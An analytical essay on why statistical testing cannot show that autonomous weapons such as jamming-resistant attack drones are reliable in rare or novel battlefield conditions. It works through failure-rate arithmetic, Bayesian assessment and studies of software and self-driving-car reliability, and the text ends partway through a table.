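# Why testing cannot demonstrate the reliability of autonomous weapons in rare and novel conditions

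## What it means to demonstrate that an autonomous weapon is reliable

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. Before an army fields one, it wants evidence that the weapon will behave acceptably. Armies have long gathered such evidence by testing weapons many times under realistic conditions and counting what goes wrong. This works for conditions that come up often on a test range, but much less well for conditions that are rare even in war, and it provides no data on conditions that nobody foresaw.

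A brigade might send a drone to attack supply trucks on a road behind enemy lines. A pilot steers it by radio and watches its video until enemy jamming cuts the link some kilometres short of the road. The drone can fly on because it carries a camera and a small computer with image-recognition software. When a vehicle comes into view, the software alone determines whether that vehicle is a target. If the software classes it as one, the drone dives, and nobody can call it back. The commander therefore has to choose before launch whether the drone may attack after it loses the link or must break off, which would let the enemy defeat the sortie with a jammer.

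Current practice is close to this. In 24 Канал's *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (2026), an analyst with a Ukrainian drone regiment describes drones that can finish a mission after jamming has cut off the operator. Often, though, the pilot has already picked the target and the software only has to keep tracking it. Valle's *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (2026) reports that pilots in Ukraine still fly the drones by hand, while neural networks recognise objects and steer the last stretch. The drone in the commander's case has to find its own target once the link is lost, which makes it an autonomous weapon. A few real weapons reportedly work this way, including the Russian V2U, which can perceive, select and engage targets without an operator, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026).

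The choice is harder because conditions can change before the weapon arrives. In an example from Just Security, a brigade launches a drone swarm at a tank formation twenty minutes after reconnaissance spotted it. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover, so the software faces a different situation from the one the commander approved at launch.

Officers give subordinates this kind of latitude under what armies call mission command, relying on the subordinates' training and common sense. A 2018 study from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit centre that advises the US government, points out that testers of a machine have to check explicitly for the failures that training and common sense prevent in people (Sparrow, Tate and colleagues, *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*).

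### Which failure, and on which road

Nobody can say whether the drone is reliable without first specifying what counts as a failure. The drone might miss a real target, the brigade might lose the drone, or the drone might attack people or objects that its operators did not intend as targets, which is called an unintended engagement. The US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) also counts unacceptable collateral damage as an unintended engagement.

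Reducing one of these failures tends to increase the other. A drone that never attacks anything causes no unintended engagements, but it is useless. The Department of Defense's definition of failure rules out this solution, because minimising failure means reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while the weapon still does its job.

A measure of reliability can hide serious harm, depending on which failures it counts. Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, reported Ukrainian officers' and investigators' account of a strike on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. Russian operators had programmed a drone to fly to a particular gas station, where its software would pick the exact target, most likely propane tanks. On the way in, it hit a wall and exploded, and three civilians died. A tally of missed targets would record that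 flight as one miss and leave out the deaths.

Once somebody has named the failure, engineers can express reliability as a failure rate: the probability of that failure per trial, hour, mile or engagement. The rate depends on what the weapon runs into, so it also needs an operational profile, which is the mix of situations a system meets in use, with the frequency of each. If situation $i$ makes up a share $p_i$ of all encounters, and the weapon fails in that situation with probability $f_i$, the failure rate per encounter is

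$$r = p_1 f_1 + p_2 f_2 + p_3 f_3 + \dots$$

The weapon's builders can work on the $f$'s, but the $p$'s depend on the place, the season and the enemy. Invented figures for the jammed drone illustrate the difference. One road carries mostly military supplies, and civilians are using the other to leave a town.

| What the drone meets | Chance that it attacks | Share of encounters, supply road | Share of encounters, evacuation road |
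|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy supply truck | 90% | 94.9% | 39% |
| Civilian vehicle | 1% | 5% | 60% |
| Enemy truck with red-cross markings, carrying wounded | 30% | 0.1% | 1% |

Only attacks in the lower two rows are unintended engagements. On the supply road they come to 0.05 × 0.01 + 0.001 × 0.30 = 0.0008, or 8 in every 10,000 encounters. The same calculation for the evacuation road gives 90 in 10,000, about eleven times as many, with the same software. If the testers count per attack instead of per encounter, the gap widens, with about one attack in 1,070 unintended on the supply road and one in 40 on the evacuation road. If they count missed targets per encounter, the drone looks better on the evacuation road (3.9% against 9.5%) simply because there are fewer targets there to miss, and a manufacturer could truthfully quote any of these figures.

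Demonstrating reliability means giving evidence that the rate of a named failure, under a named profile, is below a stated limit, and stating how strong that evidence is. A weapon can work in a test without meeting this standard. The head of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center described a one-off test in which quadcopters flew to the front line and then switched to a mode for attacking any target in a set area. Piloted drones sent to look afterwards found a couple of dead Russian soldiers, InternetUA reported in *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026). It is unclear how well the quadcopters chose their targets compared with human pilots. The account is some evidence that such weapons can find and kill soldiers, but it can't be used to calculate a failure rate because it includes neither a count of encounters nor a definition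 of failure.

The commander cannot rewrite the software on the morning of the mission but can restrict where it operates. The operating envelope is the stated set of conditions (place, weather, targets, interference) in which people are meant to use a system. A rule that forbids attacks on the evacuation road without a link narrows the envelope, and with the figures above it does as much good as an elevenfold improvement in the software. But the envelope only marks which situations the commander accepts, so two roads inside it can have very different profiles.

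The table gives the shares, but for a real weapon somebody has to estimate them. Sparrow and colleagues doubt that anybody can, because they think the relevant distributions for autonomous systems are likely to be unknown even without an adversary. When there is an adversary, the profile can also shift in response to the weapon. An enemy who learns that the drone usually spares trucks with a red cross has a reason to paint red crosses on more trucks, even though doing so is unlawful.

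### Rare conditions and novel conditions

The truck full of wounded is a rare condition, meaning a situation that is in the known operational profile but seldom occurs. Testers know that armies move casualties by truck. On the supply road, such trucks make up one encounter in a thousand but three in every eight unintended engagements. A test of 500 encounters that follows the profile has about a 60% chance of including no such trucks (0.999^500 ≈ 0.61).

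Rare conditions provide too few trials, which testers can partly remedy by staging them. For example, they can paint a red cross on a truck and fly the drone past it two hundred times. This gives them a decent estimate of how often the drone attacks such a truck, but they need other evidence to estimate how often it will encounter one. Demonstrating a very low failure rate still takes an impractical number of trials. The same sort of arithmetic produced the estimate that self-driving cars would need billions of test miles.

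Now suppose that civilians near the road start welding metal cages onto their pickups as protection against drones. When the software's makers collected their training pictures, only military vehicles had cages. The caged pickup is a novel condition, a situation absent from the training data, the tests and the profile that the testers assumed. The table has no row for it, not even one with a very low probability. Ten thousand further encounters that follow the old profile will not include a single caged pickup, so they will only make the estimate more precise for the conditions that existed before the cages appeared.

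Whether a condition is novel depends on what people knew when they trained and tested the weapon. Once someone on the test team thinks of caged pickups, the team can stage them, and they become an ordinary condition with a frequency and a failure probability. Novel conditions are therefore hard to discuss, because any example someone can write down is one that someone could have tested. This dependence on what people knew also means that no test team can show that its list of conditions is complete.

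Tight limits on where and when the weapon operates help less than one might hope. The caged pickups appear within those limits, in good weather and on a road the commander approved. The enemy is also deliberately looking for ways to surprise the system. The Department of Defense lists jamming, spoofing (feeding a system false signals), decoys and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield" among the causes of failure, and a clever opponent can use any of the first three to create a situation that nobody anticipated.

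Novel conditions can also cause many weapons to fail at once. Sparrow and colleagues warn that machines with the same design and training are likely to fail in identical ways, possibly at the same moment across a whole force. If one pilot mistakes a cage for a sign of a military vehicle, another pilot may well know better, but if the software makes that mistake, every drone with that software is liable to make it. An average failure rate does not show whether failures will cluster in this way.

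### Why the code does not settle the matter

Engineers can more or less work out what simple software will do without running trials, though they can't do this for the drone's response to a cage. Sparrow and colleagues use the example of anti-lock brakes, where the system compares a reading from an easily understood sensor with a threshold and pumps the brakes or not depending on the result. An engineer who reads the rule knows the outcome for every possible reading, including those nobody has tried. A few tests on either side of the threshold confirm that the hardware follows the rule.

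The drone's image recognition is a learned component, meaning software whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules. Developers feed it thousands of labelled pictures, and a training procedure adjusts its internal numbers, often millions of them, until the outputs mostly match the labels. The code that then runs on the drone is largely multiplication and addition. The distinction between a truck and a tractor is encoded in the internal numbers, and an engineer cannot expect to find one that stands for "wheel" or "cage".

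If two tested readings fall on the same side of a threshold, a threshold rule gives any reading between them the same result. Suppose instead that the drone uses a learned component, which correctly recognises a truck in sunshine and the same truck in snow. It will quite likely recognise the truck in slush too, but no line of code guarantees it. Sparrow and colleagues expect highly nonlinear responses in such systems, which means that a small change in the input can produce a large change in the output. They also consider it generally impossible to understand what the software is doing by following it line by line.

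The Ukrainian investigators in Zaporizhzhia had unusually good access to a weapon of this kind because its onboard computer was not encrypted. Officials told Kramer that the code revealed which types of target the Russians had trained the drone to attack, including propane tanks. But a list of target types does not show which water heaters, beer kegs or parked tankers the drone would have mistaken for a propane tank.

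The drone may still handle the caged pickup correctly. Learning from data allows software to cope with situations its makers did not anticipate, as Kramer notes, but it also prevents anyone from fully predicting what the software will do. The commander therefore cannot tell from the code whether the drone will get the pickup right.

### What testers check, and what the commander needs

Verification checks that a system meets its written specification, and validation checks that it serves its purpose in the real world. A drone can pass verification and still fail validation. If the specification requires it to recognise 90% of military trucks in daylight but doesn't mention cages, verification will not expose the problem with the pickups.

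Testing also has two stages. Developmental testing takes place while engineers are still designing the weapon, mostly under controlled conditions, and is mainly meant to find faults while they are cheap to fix. In operational testing, ordinary military users operate the weapon in conditions as close to war as the testers can arrange. The Department of Defense requires all of this for autonomous weapons and wants it to produce "sufficient confidence", but does not set a number for that.

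Besides running trials, an army can study the records of systems already in use, build tests around chosen scenarios, run simulations, or try to prove mathematically that the software has certain properties. Some of these methods may provide substantial evidence about how the weapon will treat the truck with the red cross, but none about the caged pickup. The question is which kinds of evidence apply to rare conditions, which apply to novel ones, and how much any of them can help a commander who has to decide before launch.

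## How many trials a reliability claim needs

The most direct way to learn how often a weapon fails is to run more trials. The number needed depends on the failure rate the army wants to rule out and the risk it will accept of passing an unreliable weapon by luck.

Suppose the weapon fails with probability $p$ in every trial and no trial affects another. Its chance of completing $n$ trials without a failure is then $(1-p)^n$. If $p$ is 1 in 10,000, the weapon has about a 90% chance of completing 1,000 trials without a failure, so that result is hardly evidence that the true rate is any lower. Its chance of completing 30,000 is only about 5%, so testers who see 30,000 trials without a failure can conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000.

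In symbols,

$$C = 1-(1-p)^n$$

where $C$ is the confidence level, meaning how often the procedure would give a correct bound if testers repeated the whole test many times. Solving for the number of trials gives

$$n = \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{-\ln(1-C)}{p}$$

At 95% confidence, the numerator of the last fraction is almost exactly 3, so the army needs about $3/p$ failure-free trials. It needs about $4.6/p$ at 99% confidence and $0.7/p$ at 50%.

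The chance that a weapon is good enough depends partly on how likely that seemed before the test. The formula leaves this out, so a 95% confidence level does not mean a 95% chance that the weapon is good enough.

### Thirty thousand engagements

Suppose an army wants to show that at most one engagement in 10,000 is unintended. The formula requires 29,956 engagements with no unintended ones. If the testers allow one failure, the number rises to about 47,000, and if they allow two, it rises to about 63,000. They have to choose how many failures to allow before they start. If they plan for 30,000 engagements without a failure, but extend the test to 47,000 when one occurs, they give a bad weapon two chances to pass. A weapon with a failure rate of exactly one in 10,000 then has a nearly 8% chance of passing instead of 5%.

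A weapon that is more reliable than claimed can easily fail this test. If its true failure rate is 1 in 20,000, half the claimed rate, it has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 engagements without a failure. Even at 1 in 100,000, it would fail the test about a quarter of the time. A weapon therefore needs to be much more reliable than claimed to have a decent chance of passing.

Real weapon trials are usually far smaller. If a weapon succeeds in all thirty shots of a trial, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that it succeeds at least about 90% of the time ($0.05^{1/30} \approx 0.905$). The jammed drone on the evacuation road, where one attack in 40 was unintended, would have a 47% chance of making thirty attacks without an unintended one.

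Staging encounters helps a lot when a condition is rare but its frequency is known. If testers fly the drone past a truck with a red cross two hundred times and it never attacks, they can put the chance of an attack below about 1.5%. Such trucks make up one in a thousand encounters on the supply road, so they would account for at most 1.5 unintended engagements per 100,000 encounters. Without staging, testers would need about 200,000 encounters on the road to reach the same bound, because they would have to wait for the trucks to turn up.

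These numbers hold only if the tests resemble later use and the trials are independent. Two hundred passes in one afternoon, with the same truck in the same light, probably provide much less evidence than two hundred independent trials.

### A target that takes a million years

Software can have a failure rate even though it doesn't wear out and a program that fails on a particular input will generally fail on it every time. The randomness comes from the inputs, because nobody knows when the next one that triggers a fault will arrive. This holds for a learned component as well. The drone may treat a given picture the same way every time, but which pictures it gets depends on what is on the road.

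In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli worked out what this means for software that controls things like aircraft. Their example was a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour mission. Such a system runs for about 10 billion hours, on average, before it fails. Testers can shorten the wait by running many copies at once.

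| Copies on test | Expected time until the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

These tests are the shortest possible because they stop at the first failure, but one failure gives only a very rough estimate. Butler and Finelli add that such systems usually cost too much to make more than ten copies.

Extrapolating from earlier failures does not avoid the long wait. In this method, a team runs a program until it fails, fixes the bug and runs it again. Each fix should make the next failure rarer, so the team could use the trend to estimate the reliability of the latest version without testing that version for long. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued,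 the team would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the one-in-a-billion target, and finding the twenty-third alone would take about 340,000 years at ten inputs per second. For the other five programs, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

*The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) explains why debugging slows down. Frequent faults tend to get caught early, so the remaining ones are harder to find, and fixing each one improves reliability less. The paper cites data on large IBM systems in which about a third of the faults were so rare that each would appear roughly once in 5,000 years of running. One such fault hardly affects reliability, but a large program can contain many of them.

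Engineers have also tried to achieve a low failure rate by having three teams write the same program separately and using the majority output. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two versions fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. In the best-known experiment, which Butler and Finelli describe, researchers ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together much more often than independence predicts. Littlewood's explanation is that some inputs are harder than others, so programmers working separately still make mistakes on the same ones.

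A drone maker might try something similar by fitting two separately trained recognisers and letting the drone attack only when both see a military truck. If each wrongly accepts one civilian vehicle in a hundred, and their mistakes are independent, both will wrongly accept the same vehicle one time in 10,000. But a muddy pickup with a tarpaulin over the back, seen at dusk, is hard for both, so their mistakes may coincide more often than that. The second recogniser will probably help, but to show how much, testers have to count the joint mistakes directly, which again requires the 30,000 trials.

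Nobody expects a drone to meet the one-in-a-billion target, and Butler and Finelli's argument, which is about extreme reliability, doesn't rule out testing for more modest claims. An army that would accept one unintended engagement in 1,000 would need about 3,000 trials without one to demonstrate that rate, which is feasible with a determined test programme. But a modest rate can still mean a lot of harm when the weapon is used heavily. A force that makes 100,000 engagements a year would expect 100 unintended ones at a rate of 1 in 1,000, and 10 at a rate of 1 in 10,000. To expect only one every ten years, it would need a rate of 1 in a million, which would take about 3 million clean trials to demonstrate.

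### Where the billions of miles come from

Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, did the same kind of arithmetic for self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). They used human drivers as their benchmark. In 2013, crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven.

To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars cause no more than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without killing anyone. That distance is 3 divided by the fatality rate. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover it.

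Some cars will kill people, however, so Kalra and Paddock also asked how far a fleet must drive to measure its fatality rate to within 20%. With $x$ deaths, the 95% margin of error is about $1.96/\sqrt{x}$ of the estimate, so a 20% margin requires 96 deaths. At the fatality rate of human drivers, a fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to record that many.

The largest of the three main estimates is the mileage needed to show that the cars are safer than human drivers, assuming they are 20% safer. Kalra and Paddock wanted at most a 5% chance of declaring the cars safer if they were no better than human drivers, and an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it was real (80% power). This takes 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the hundred cars. A test that stopped at 5 billion miles would have only a 50% chance of detecting the improvement.

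The figures are far smaller for injuries and crashes, which are much more common.

| What the fleet has to show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than this, with no failures | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
| Its own rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
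| A rate 20% better than human drivers, at 80% power | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles when Kalra and Paddock wrote, and robotaxi fleets have since driven far more. But the calculation still holds, because it depends only on the rates and the error margins.

Better systems are harder to assess, because the precision of the estimate depends on the number of failures observed, and a better system fails less often in the same number of trials. If engineers halve a car's fatality rate, the fleet has to drive twice as far to record the 96 deaths the estimate requires. An army that wanted to measure a rate of one unintended engagement in 10,000 to within 20% would need about 960,000 engagements. If engineers then cut that rate to a tenth, the army would need 9.6 million engagements to measure the new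 rate with the same precision.

Showing that a system beats a fixed benchmark takes less testing when the improvement is large. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, a fleet 50% safer than human drivers would need about 1.1 billion miles to demonstrate it, a tenth of what a fleet 20% safer would need. A fleet 5% safer would need 215 billion. But they found that a hundred cars could not practically demonstrate any reduction in deaths between 5% and 90%.

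Kalra and Paddock treat the fatality rate of human drivers as known, although it is an estimate and changes over time (it was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994). An army has a worse problem, because to claim that a drone makes fewer unintended engagements than a human pilot, it needs the pilot's rate on the same roads against the same enemy. It is unclear where it would get a trustworthy one.

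### Counting lesser failures

If deaths are too rare to count, testers could count injuries and crashes instead and infer the number of deaths from them. Among human drivers there are about 71 reported injuries for every death, so a fleet with half the injuries might also have half the deaths.

Estimating deaths from injuries works only if the ratio between them stays the same when software replaces the driver, and there isn't much reason to think it does. Software might avoid nearly all the small bumps in car parks and still occasionally fail to detect a lorry across the motorway. Testers could check the ratio by counting deaths as well as injuries, but they turned to injuries because there were too few deaths to measure the rate directly.

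A popular proxy for the safety of self-driving cars was the number of disengagements, when a human safety driver takes over from the software. Disengagements are frequent enough to plot from month to month. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) found that models of past disengagements can help companies plan their testing, but they warn against treating the trend as a measure of safety. As the software improves, drivers trust it more and pay less attention, so part of the fall in disengagements may come from drivers missing moments when they should take over. A company judged by its disengagements also has a reason to reduce the number without making the car safer.

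A supervised drone has the same weakness. If a pilot watches the video and calls off any attack on the wrong vehicle, the army can count the cancelled attacks. But after fifty good attacks in a row, the pilot is likely to watch the fifty-first less closely. The count also comes from flights with a working link, while the army wants to know what the drone does without one.

Missed targets are common and easy to count, but the count can rise as the drone gets safer, because a more cautious drone misses more trucks and hits fewer civilians. Proxy errors can still show that a drone is unready. One that often picks the wrong vehicle on the range is clearly not ready. A low error count is much weaker evidence that a drone is ready, because nobody has measured the failure that the proxy stands in for.

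### When millions of tests are cheap

A small program can be run thirty thousand times without the expense of thirty thousand drone flights. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues from this that engineers give up too easily on quantifying reliability. Ashmore's team at the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory had built an automatic test environment and used it on a control algorithm already in service. It ran 320 tests per second on each processor core. Claiming a failure rate of 1 in a million at 99% confidence takes about 4.6 million tests without a failure, which one core could finish in four hours.

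Some programs are small enough to test completely. One of Ashmore's examples takes three 8-bit numbers and three yes-or-no flags as input, which makes about 134 million combinations. A modest 32-core computer could test them all within a day, and no statistics would then be needed to determine whether the program meets its specification.

Ashmore also gives a good argument that a rough number is better than none. Suppose a system fails if part C fails, or if the software and its mechanical backup both fail. C fails with probability 1 in 100,000 and the backup with probability 1 in 100. Engineers who assume that the software practically never fails will work on C. But if they can justify only a failure probability of 1 in 100 for the software, the chance that it and the backup both fail is 1 in 10,000 (assuming independent failures). That is ten times the risk from C, so they would have been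 improving the wrong part. An estimate within a factor of ten is enough to avoid this mistake.

This kind of testing has worked on safety-critical systems. Littlewood describes the software that helps protect the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England. The relevant failure is not responding to a demand to act. Supporting a claim of at most 1 failure in 1,000 demands with 99% confidence takes about 4,600 demands without a failure, and a claim of 1 in 10,000 takes about 46,000. Engineers ran a statistical test of this kind after the plant was licensed. Earlier tests had not represented real demands well enough to support a direct claim, and experts had settled on 1 in 1,000, although the original requirement was 1 in 10,000.

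Ashmore acknowledges that the approach works only if test inputs occur in the same proportions as in service and millions of answers can be checked automatically. For software that runs continuously, reliability is claimed per hour, so the 4.6 million tests become 4.6 million hours of testing, which Ashmore thinks stretches plausibility.

Parts of the drone fit Ashmore's case well. A rule that forbids attacks outside a certain area takes only a few numbers as input, and a computer can check millions of positions against a map overnight. The image recogniser does not fit, because even a picture of 100 by 100 pixels with 256 shades of grey has more than $10^{24,000}$ possible versions, too many to test. Testers could run millions of stored pictures through the recogniser, but a person would have to label each one first, and the result would apply only to pictures like those. An army can therefore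 have excellent figures for the simple parts of the weapon and poor ones for the part that picks the target.

### Starting from earlier evidence

The failure-free bound uses only trial results. A team that has spent two years inspecting the design and running simulations knows something about the weapon before the first flight, and it seems wasteful to ignore that. Bayesian statistics lets the assessor include this knowledge in a prior, which is a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates, and update those probabilities as results come in.

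Littlewood reports a result, published with Lorenzo Strigini in 1993, that an assessor who knows only that a system has run for $t$ hours without failing can give it only even odds of lasting another $t$ hours. One way to derive this is to treat all failure rates as equally plausible before testing. The chance of surviving a further $s$ hours is then $t/(t+s)$, which is one half when $s$ equals $t$. For a 99% chance of surviving the next $s$ hours, the system must already have run for $99s$ hours without failing.

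The version for separate trials is almost the same. After 30 engagements without a failure, the chance that the next 30 will also be free of failures is 31/61, or about 51%. The chance of no failures in the next 3,000 is about 1%. These figures are probably too pessimistic for a real weapon, because they assume that a failure rate of 80% is as plausible before testing as one near zero, which few engineers would believe. But they show that little of the army's confidence can come from the 30 engagements alone.

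Choosing a better prior is difficult, because with few or no failures the choice has a large effect on the answer. Assessors can rarely justify a complete set of probabilities, but they may be able to defend a single statement, such as "I am 90% sure that this weapon meets its design goal." In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) build on such statements using conservative Bayesian inference, which takes the result from the least favourable of all the priors that agree with the statement.

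Suppose the drone's design goal is one unintended engagement in a million, and the army wants to claim at most 1 in 10,000. Before any trials, the assessor is 90% sure that the drone meets the goal. In the least favourable prior, that 90% sits exactly at 1 in a million, and the other 10% sits just above 1 in 10,000, because a weapon that barely misses the limit is the hardest kind of bad weapon to expose. After $n$ clean engagements, the probability that the claim holds is at least

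$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n+(1-\theta)(1-p)^n}$$

where $\theta$ is the starting confidence, $\varepsilon$ the design goal and $p$ the claim. With these numbers it reaches 95% after about 7,500 clean engagements, a quarter of what the failure-free bound demands. The answer changes a great deal with the starting confidence.

| Confidence before testing that the drone meets its goal | Clean engagements needed |
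|---|---|
| 10% | 51,900 |
| 50% | 29,700 |
| 90% | 7,500 |
| 95% | 0 |

An assessor who starts with 95% confidence needs no trials, because the conclusion was already in the prior. In Zhao and colleagues' figures for cars, the number of miles needed also depends on starting confidence. An assessor who starts with 90% confidence that the cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers needs 69 million fatality-free miles to show that they are at least as safe as human drivers, compared with Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. An assessor who starts with 10% confidence needs 476 million.

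A strong prior can increase the amount of testing needed after a failure. For a claim of 0.41 deaths per 100 million miles after one death, Zhao and colleagues' method requires 3.9 billion miles with the 90% prior, while an assessor who treats all rates as equally plausible needs only 1.15 billion.

An assessor needs grounds for the 90% confidence. For cars, Zhao and colleagues point to simple safety systems that work alongside the learned components and can, for example, stop the car. Engineers can check such a system by ordinary means. The drone also has a safe action, which is to break off the attack, but it has to detect when to do so. A simple monitor can detect that the drone has left its area or exceeded its time limit, but not that the truck ahead is carrying wounded soldiers. For that the drone relies on its image recogniser, and an assessor would struggle to justify 90% confidence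 in the recogniser without the trials that the prior is supposed to avoid.

### Records that leave out the kind of failure

The calculations so far assume that the army's records contain what the assessor needs. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, August 2026) examines what happens when the records show that a failure occurred but not which kind. Its example is a monitor in a self-driving car that can raise a false alarm or miss a real danger. For a drone, the corresponding failures are attacking the wrong vehicle and failing to attack the right one.

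Knowing the type of each failure makes no difference while a monitor has no failures on record, but it can matter a great deal after the first one. Salako and Muhammad calculated how many further failure-free decisions an assessor would need to regain 95% confidence in the monitor's overall failure rate. In one of their cases, where the failure followed a very long clean record, an assessor who knew its type needed about a thousand times as many as one who did not. If the assessor who knew the type also had no evidence that a good monitor would sometimes make each kind of error, no number of failure-free decisions was enough.

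The type of failure is evidence about how good a monitor is. A sceptic may suspect that a good monitor would make almost all of its errors in one direction, such as raising false alarms. A missed danger would then count heavily against the monitor being good. If the record doesn't give the type of failure, an assessor can use the cautious method correctly and still be too optimistic. To avoid this, Salako and Muhammad work through every combination of failure types that fits the record and keep the worst result.

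Their examples involve extremely low failure rates, and the factor of a thousand won't apply to a drone. But the records for a drone could easily be this coarse. If the link is down when the drone dives, the brigade may know only that the supply truck is still there the next morning, and not what the drone hit, which could be a tree or a family car.

Salako and Muhammad also let the assessor doubt that successive decisions are independent. Clean results then raise confidence at first, but after a long enough run they lower it, eventually towards zero. A very long clean run may just mean that conditions stayed easy throughout, as they might if an army flew all its trials in one dry summer month.

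### What an update does to the record

Armies also change the software while they collect the evidence. If the drone attacks the wrong vehicle during a trial, the engineers will want to retrain it, and it is then unclear how well the earlier trials apply to the retrained drone. Zhao and colleagues note that the redesign after a fatal failure can make the old data obsolete.

Littlewood's cautious rule is to treat the repaired program as a new one and count only the failure-free trials since the last fix. Most repairs make software better, but a repair can also introduce a new fault, and nothing in the earlier record limits how bad that fault might be. The rule seems even more appropriate for a learned component, because retraining can change millions of internal numbers at once, whereas a programmer who corrects one line knows which lines stayed the same. Retraining a drone to leave tractors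 alone, for example, may also change how it treats fire engines.

If the assessor has reason to believe that the new version is no worse than the old one, some of the old version's record can count toward the new one. Zhao and colleagues start with an old version that has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough to support the claim that it is as safe as human drivers. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the whole record counts and the new version needs no more miles. At 99% certainty it needs another 19 million, and at 80% about 170 million. With the drone figures from the table above, if the old version had 7,500 clean engagements, the new version would need about 2,100 more at 99% certainty and about 19,000 more at 80%.

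At 80% certainty, the new version needs more trials than the old version originally did, because the assessor starts with weaker evidence. The assessor began with 90% confidence that the old version met its design goal, but has only 80% confidence that the new version is no worse than the old one. If the assessor can defend 90% confidence in the new version directly, starting afresh takes fewer trials.

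A change of surroundings raises a similar problem even when the software stays the same. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a car that has driven through autumn and winter and now faces spring and summer, when there is less rain and darkness. In the paper's example, if the assessor is 90% confident that the new season is no more dangerous, 1,000 clean winter scenarios provide about as much evidence as 120 clean summer ones, and further winter driving adds less and less. The paper leaves software updates to future work.

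Those terms are fairly generous, since the car is moving into easier conditions and weather records can support the assessor's belief. A drone that worked in spring may face new decoys by autumn, placed by people who have studied its behavior. An assessor would find it hard to defend 90% confidence that autumn conditions are no worse.

Developers can reduce the effect of updates by keeping a simple safety system fixed while the learned component changes. If the fixed system prevents most of the harm, the overall failure rate may stay roughly constant across versions. Zhao and colleagues offer this only as a first approximation, because each new version makes different mistakes for the fixed system to catch. The safety-argument templates that Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote for the UK's defence laboratory include a separate branch for changes to the system, where a developer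 has to argue that each change is adequate and that engineers have implemented and deployed it correctly.

Frequent updates therefore limit the reliability an army can claim, however long it keeps testing. Suppose a brigade receives new drone software every month and carries out 1,000 engagements between updates. Under Littlewood's rule, even after a month with no unintended engagements, the brigade can claim only that fewer than about 1 in 330 is unintended, and the count restarts with each new version.

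## Why trials say little about conditions they did not contain

Suppose a brigade stops updating its drone and completes 30,000 engagements, none of them unintended. The failure-free bound then puts the failure rate below 1 in 10,000, but only if later engagements come from the same operational profile as the first 30,000. Another 30,000 failure-free engagements on the same road would not make that assumption any more likely to hold.

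### How exact the match has to be

Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, argues that engineers have to take this condition literally, so the inputs a program will receive must have the same distribution as those in its operating records. Ladkin's example is critical software with a maintenance mode, which lets an engineer inspect its internal data. A particular combination of inputs switches the mode on, and the software then stops doing its normal job. The supplier's records usually leave out any time spent in this mode. If a new customer's equipment occasionally sends that combination, the software will occasionally fail, no matter how many failure-free hours the supplier has logged and even if the customer's inputs otherwise match the records.

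Sometimes nobody thinks to record the condition that later changes. Ladkin describes an assessment in which a developer said its software did not depend on GPS. The software had no use for location data, and the developer had deliberately avoided any link to it. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer anyway, and the software soon stopped working as intended. Years of records from places with good GPS reception would not have revealed the problem, and probably would not have included any data on GPS.

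Complicated software can hardly ever meet the condition literally. Ladkin considers a customer whose records show about 100 million failure-free hours for an operating system. A single run, from start-up to shutdown, involves so many inputs that the same sequence has probably never occurred twice, and Ladkin cannot see how anyone could show that future runs will match past ones. The drone has the same problem, since no two flights produce the same video.

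An army can accept tests that don't fully match the conditions a weapon will face if it knows what share of those conditions will differ from the tests and how badly the weapon might perform in the ones that differ.

### One encounter in a hundred

Let $p$ be the failure rate in the conditions that the trials covered, $q$ the share of encounters in novel conditions, and $f$ the failure rate in those. The total failure rate is then

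$$r = (1-q)\,p + q f$$

If the tested failure rate $p$ is 1 in 10,000, 1% of encounters are novel, and the drone fails in a tenth of those, the overall failure rate is 0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.1 ≈ 0.0011. This is about 11 failures per 10,000 encounters, or eleven times the tested rate. Ten of those 11 failures come from the novel encounters. The table gives the overall rate for other values, as a multiple of the tested rate.

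| Share of encounters that are novel | Drone fails in 1% of them | In 10% | In 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.1 | 2 | 6 |
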